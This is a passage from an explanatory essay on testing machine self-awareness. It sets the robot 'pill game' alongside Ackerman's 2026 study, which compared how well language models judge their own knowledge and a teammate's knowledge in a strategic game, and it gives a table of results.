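These controls would show whether a robot can keep track of its own speech, but a robot could pass all of them without being self-conscious. Brody and colleagues say that their robot has a "representation of agency" and avoid the usual scientific term, "sense of agency", so as not to suggest that it feels anything.

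### A test of self-knowledge for language models

The pill game also doesn't compare what a player can work out about itself with what it can work out about someone else. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, made that comparison for language models, using a game in which they have to act on the information they have instead of describing it.

The model plays A, with B as its teammate, against C and D. It reads a description of players entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. Players don't learn what happens to the objects while they are outside. At the end, the model is told which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model may ask another player what is in the container, tell another player what is in it, or pass. Asking or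 telling loses half a point, and passing loses nothing.

In the self-knowledge task, the model will have to answer. If it saw the last object go into the container and nobody could have changed the contents since, it should pass. If it left the room while others stayed behind, its information may be out of date, so it should ask its teammate. In a parallel task, the teammate will have to answer, and the model must judge whether the teammate missed something and needs to be told. A player who always makes the same choice scores 50 per cent on either task.

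Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. The people judged themselves and others about equally well. When the models had to act immediately, the most recent ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. Some models reached the human level on both tasks when they could write out their reasoning first.

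Two further experiments looked for the cause in models that had to respond immediately. In one, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. In the other, the model read the story and answered one-word questions about who knew what. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

| Whose knowledge the model had to judge | Normal game | Game with a list of what each player knew | Direct questions about the story |
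|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Its teammate's | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |

The list helped a lot, so the models could follow the rules and choose a sensible action once they knew who was ignorant. Their answers to the direct questions suggest that they had trouble recognising their own ignorance. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right 98.3 per cent of the time about its teammate and 52.5 per cent about itself. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and Ackerman does not claim that language models are inherently unable to do this without written reasoning.

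In their written reasoning, models that kept calling themselves "you", as the instructions did, tended to do worse on the self-knowledge task than those that switched to "I". Models that used "I" very often also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer. These are only correlations, so the pronoun may not have caused the difference in performance.

As in the pill test, the designers told the player who it was. They wrote "You are player A" in the instructions, much as the Rensselaer translation program turned "you" into R3. A model can then succeed by reasoning that A, like any other player, misses what happens in the room while outside it. Floridi's zombie could do this without thinking of A as itself, so a model's success doesn't show that it has a self either.

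The parallel task would still be a useful addition to the pill game. A tester could let R3 hear R1 say "I don't know" and then ask R3 whether R1 had taken a dumbing pill. A player that could answer this question about R1 but not about itself would understand the pill and the logic but lack the recognition that Floridi wanted to test. The simulated R3 would probably answer both questions equally easily, because its prover would start from a formula that already identified the speaker.
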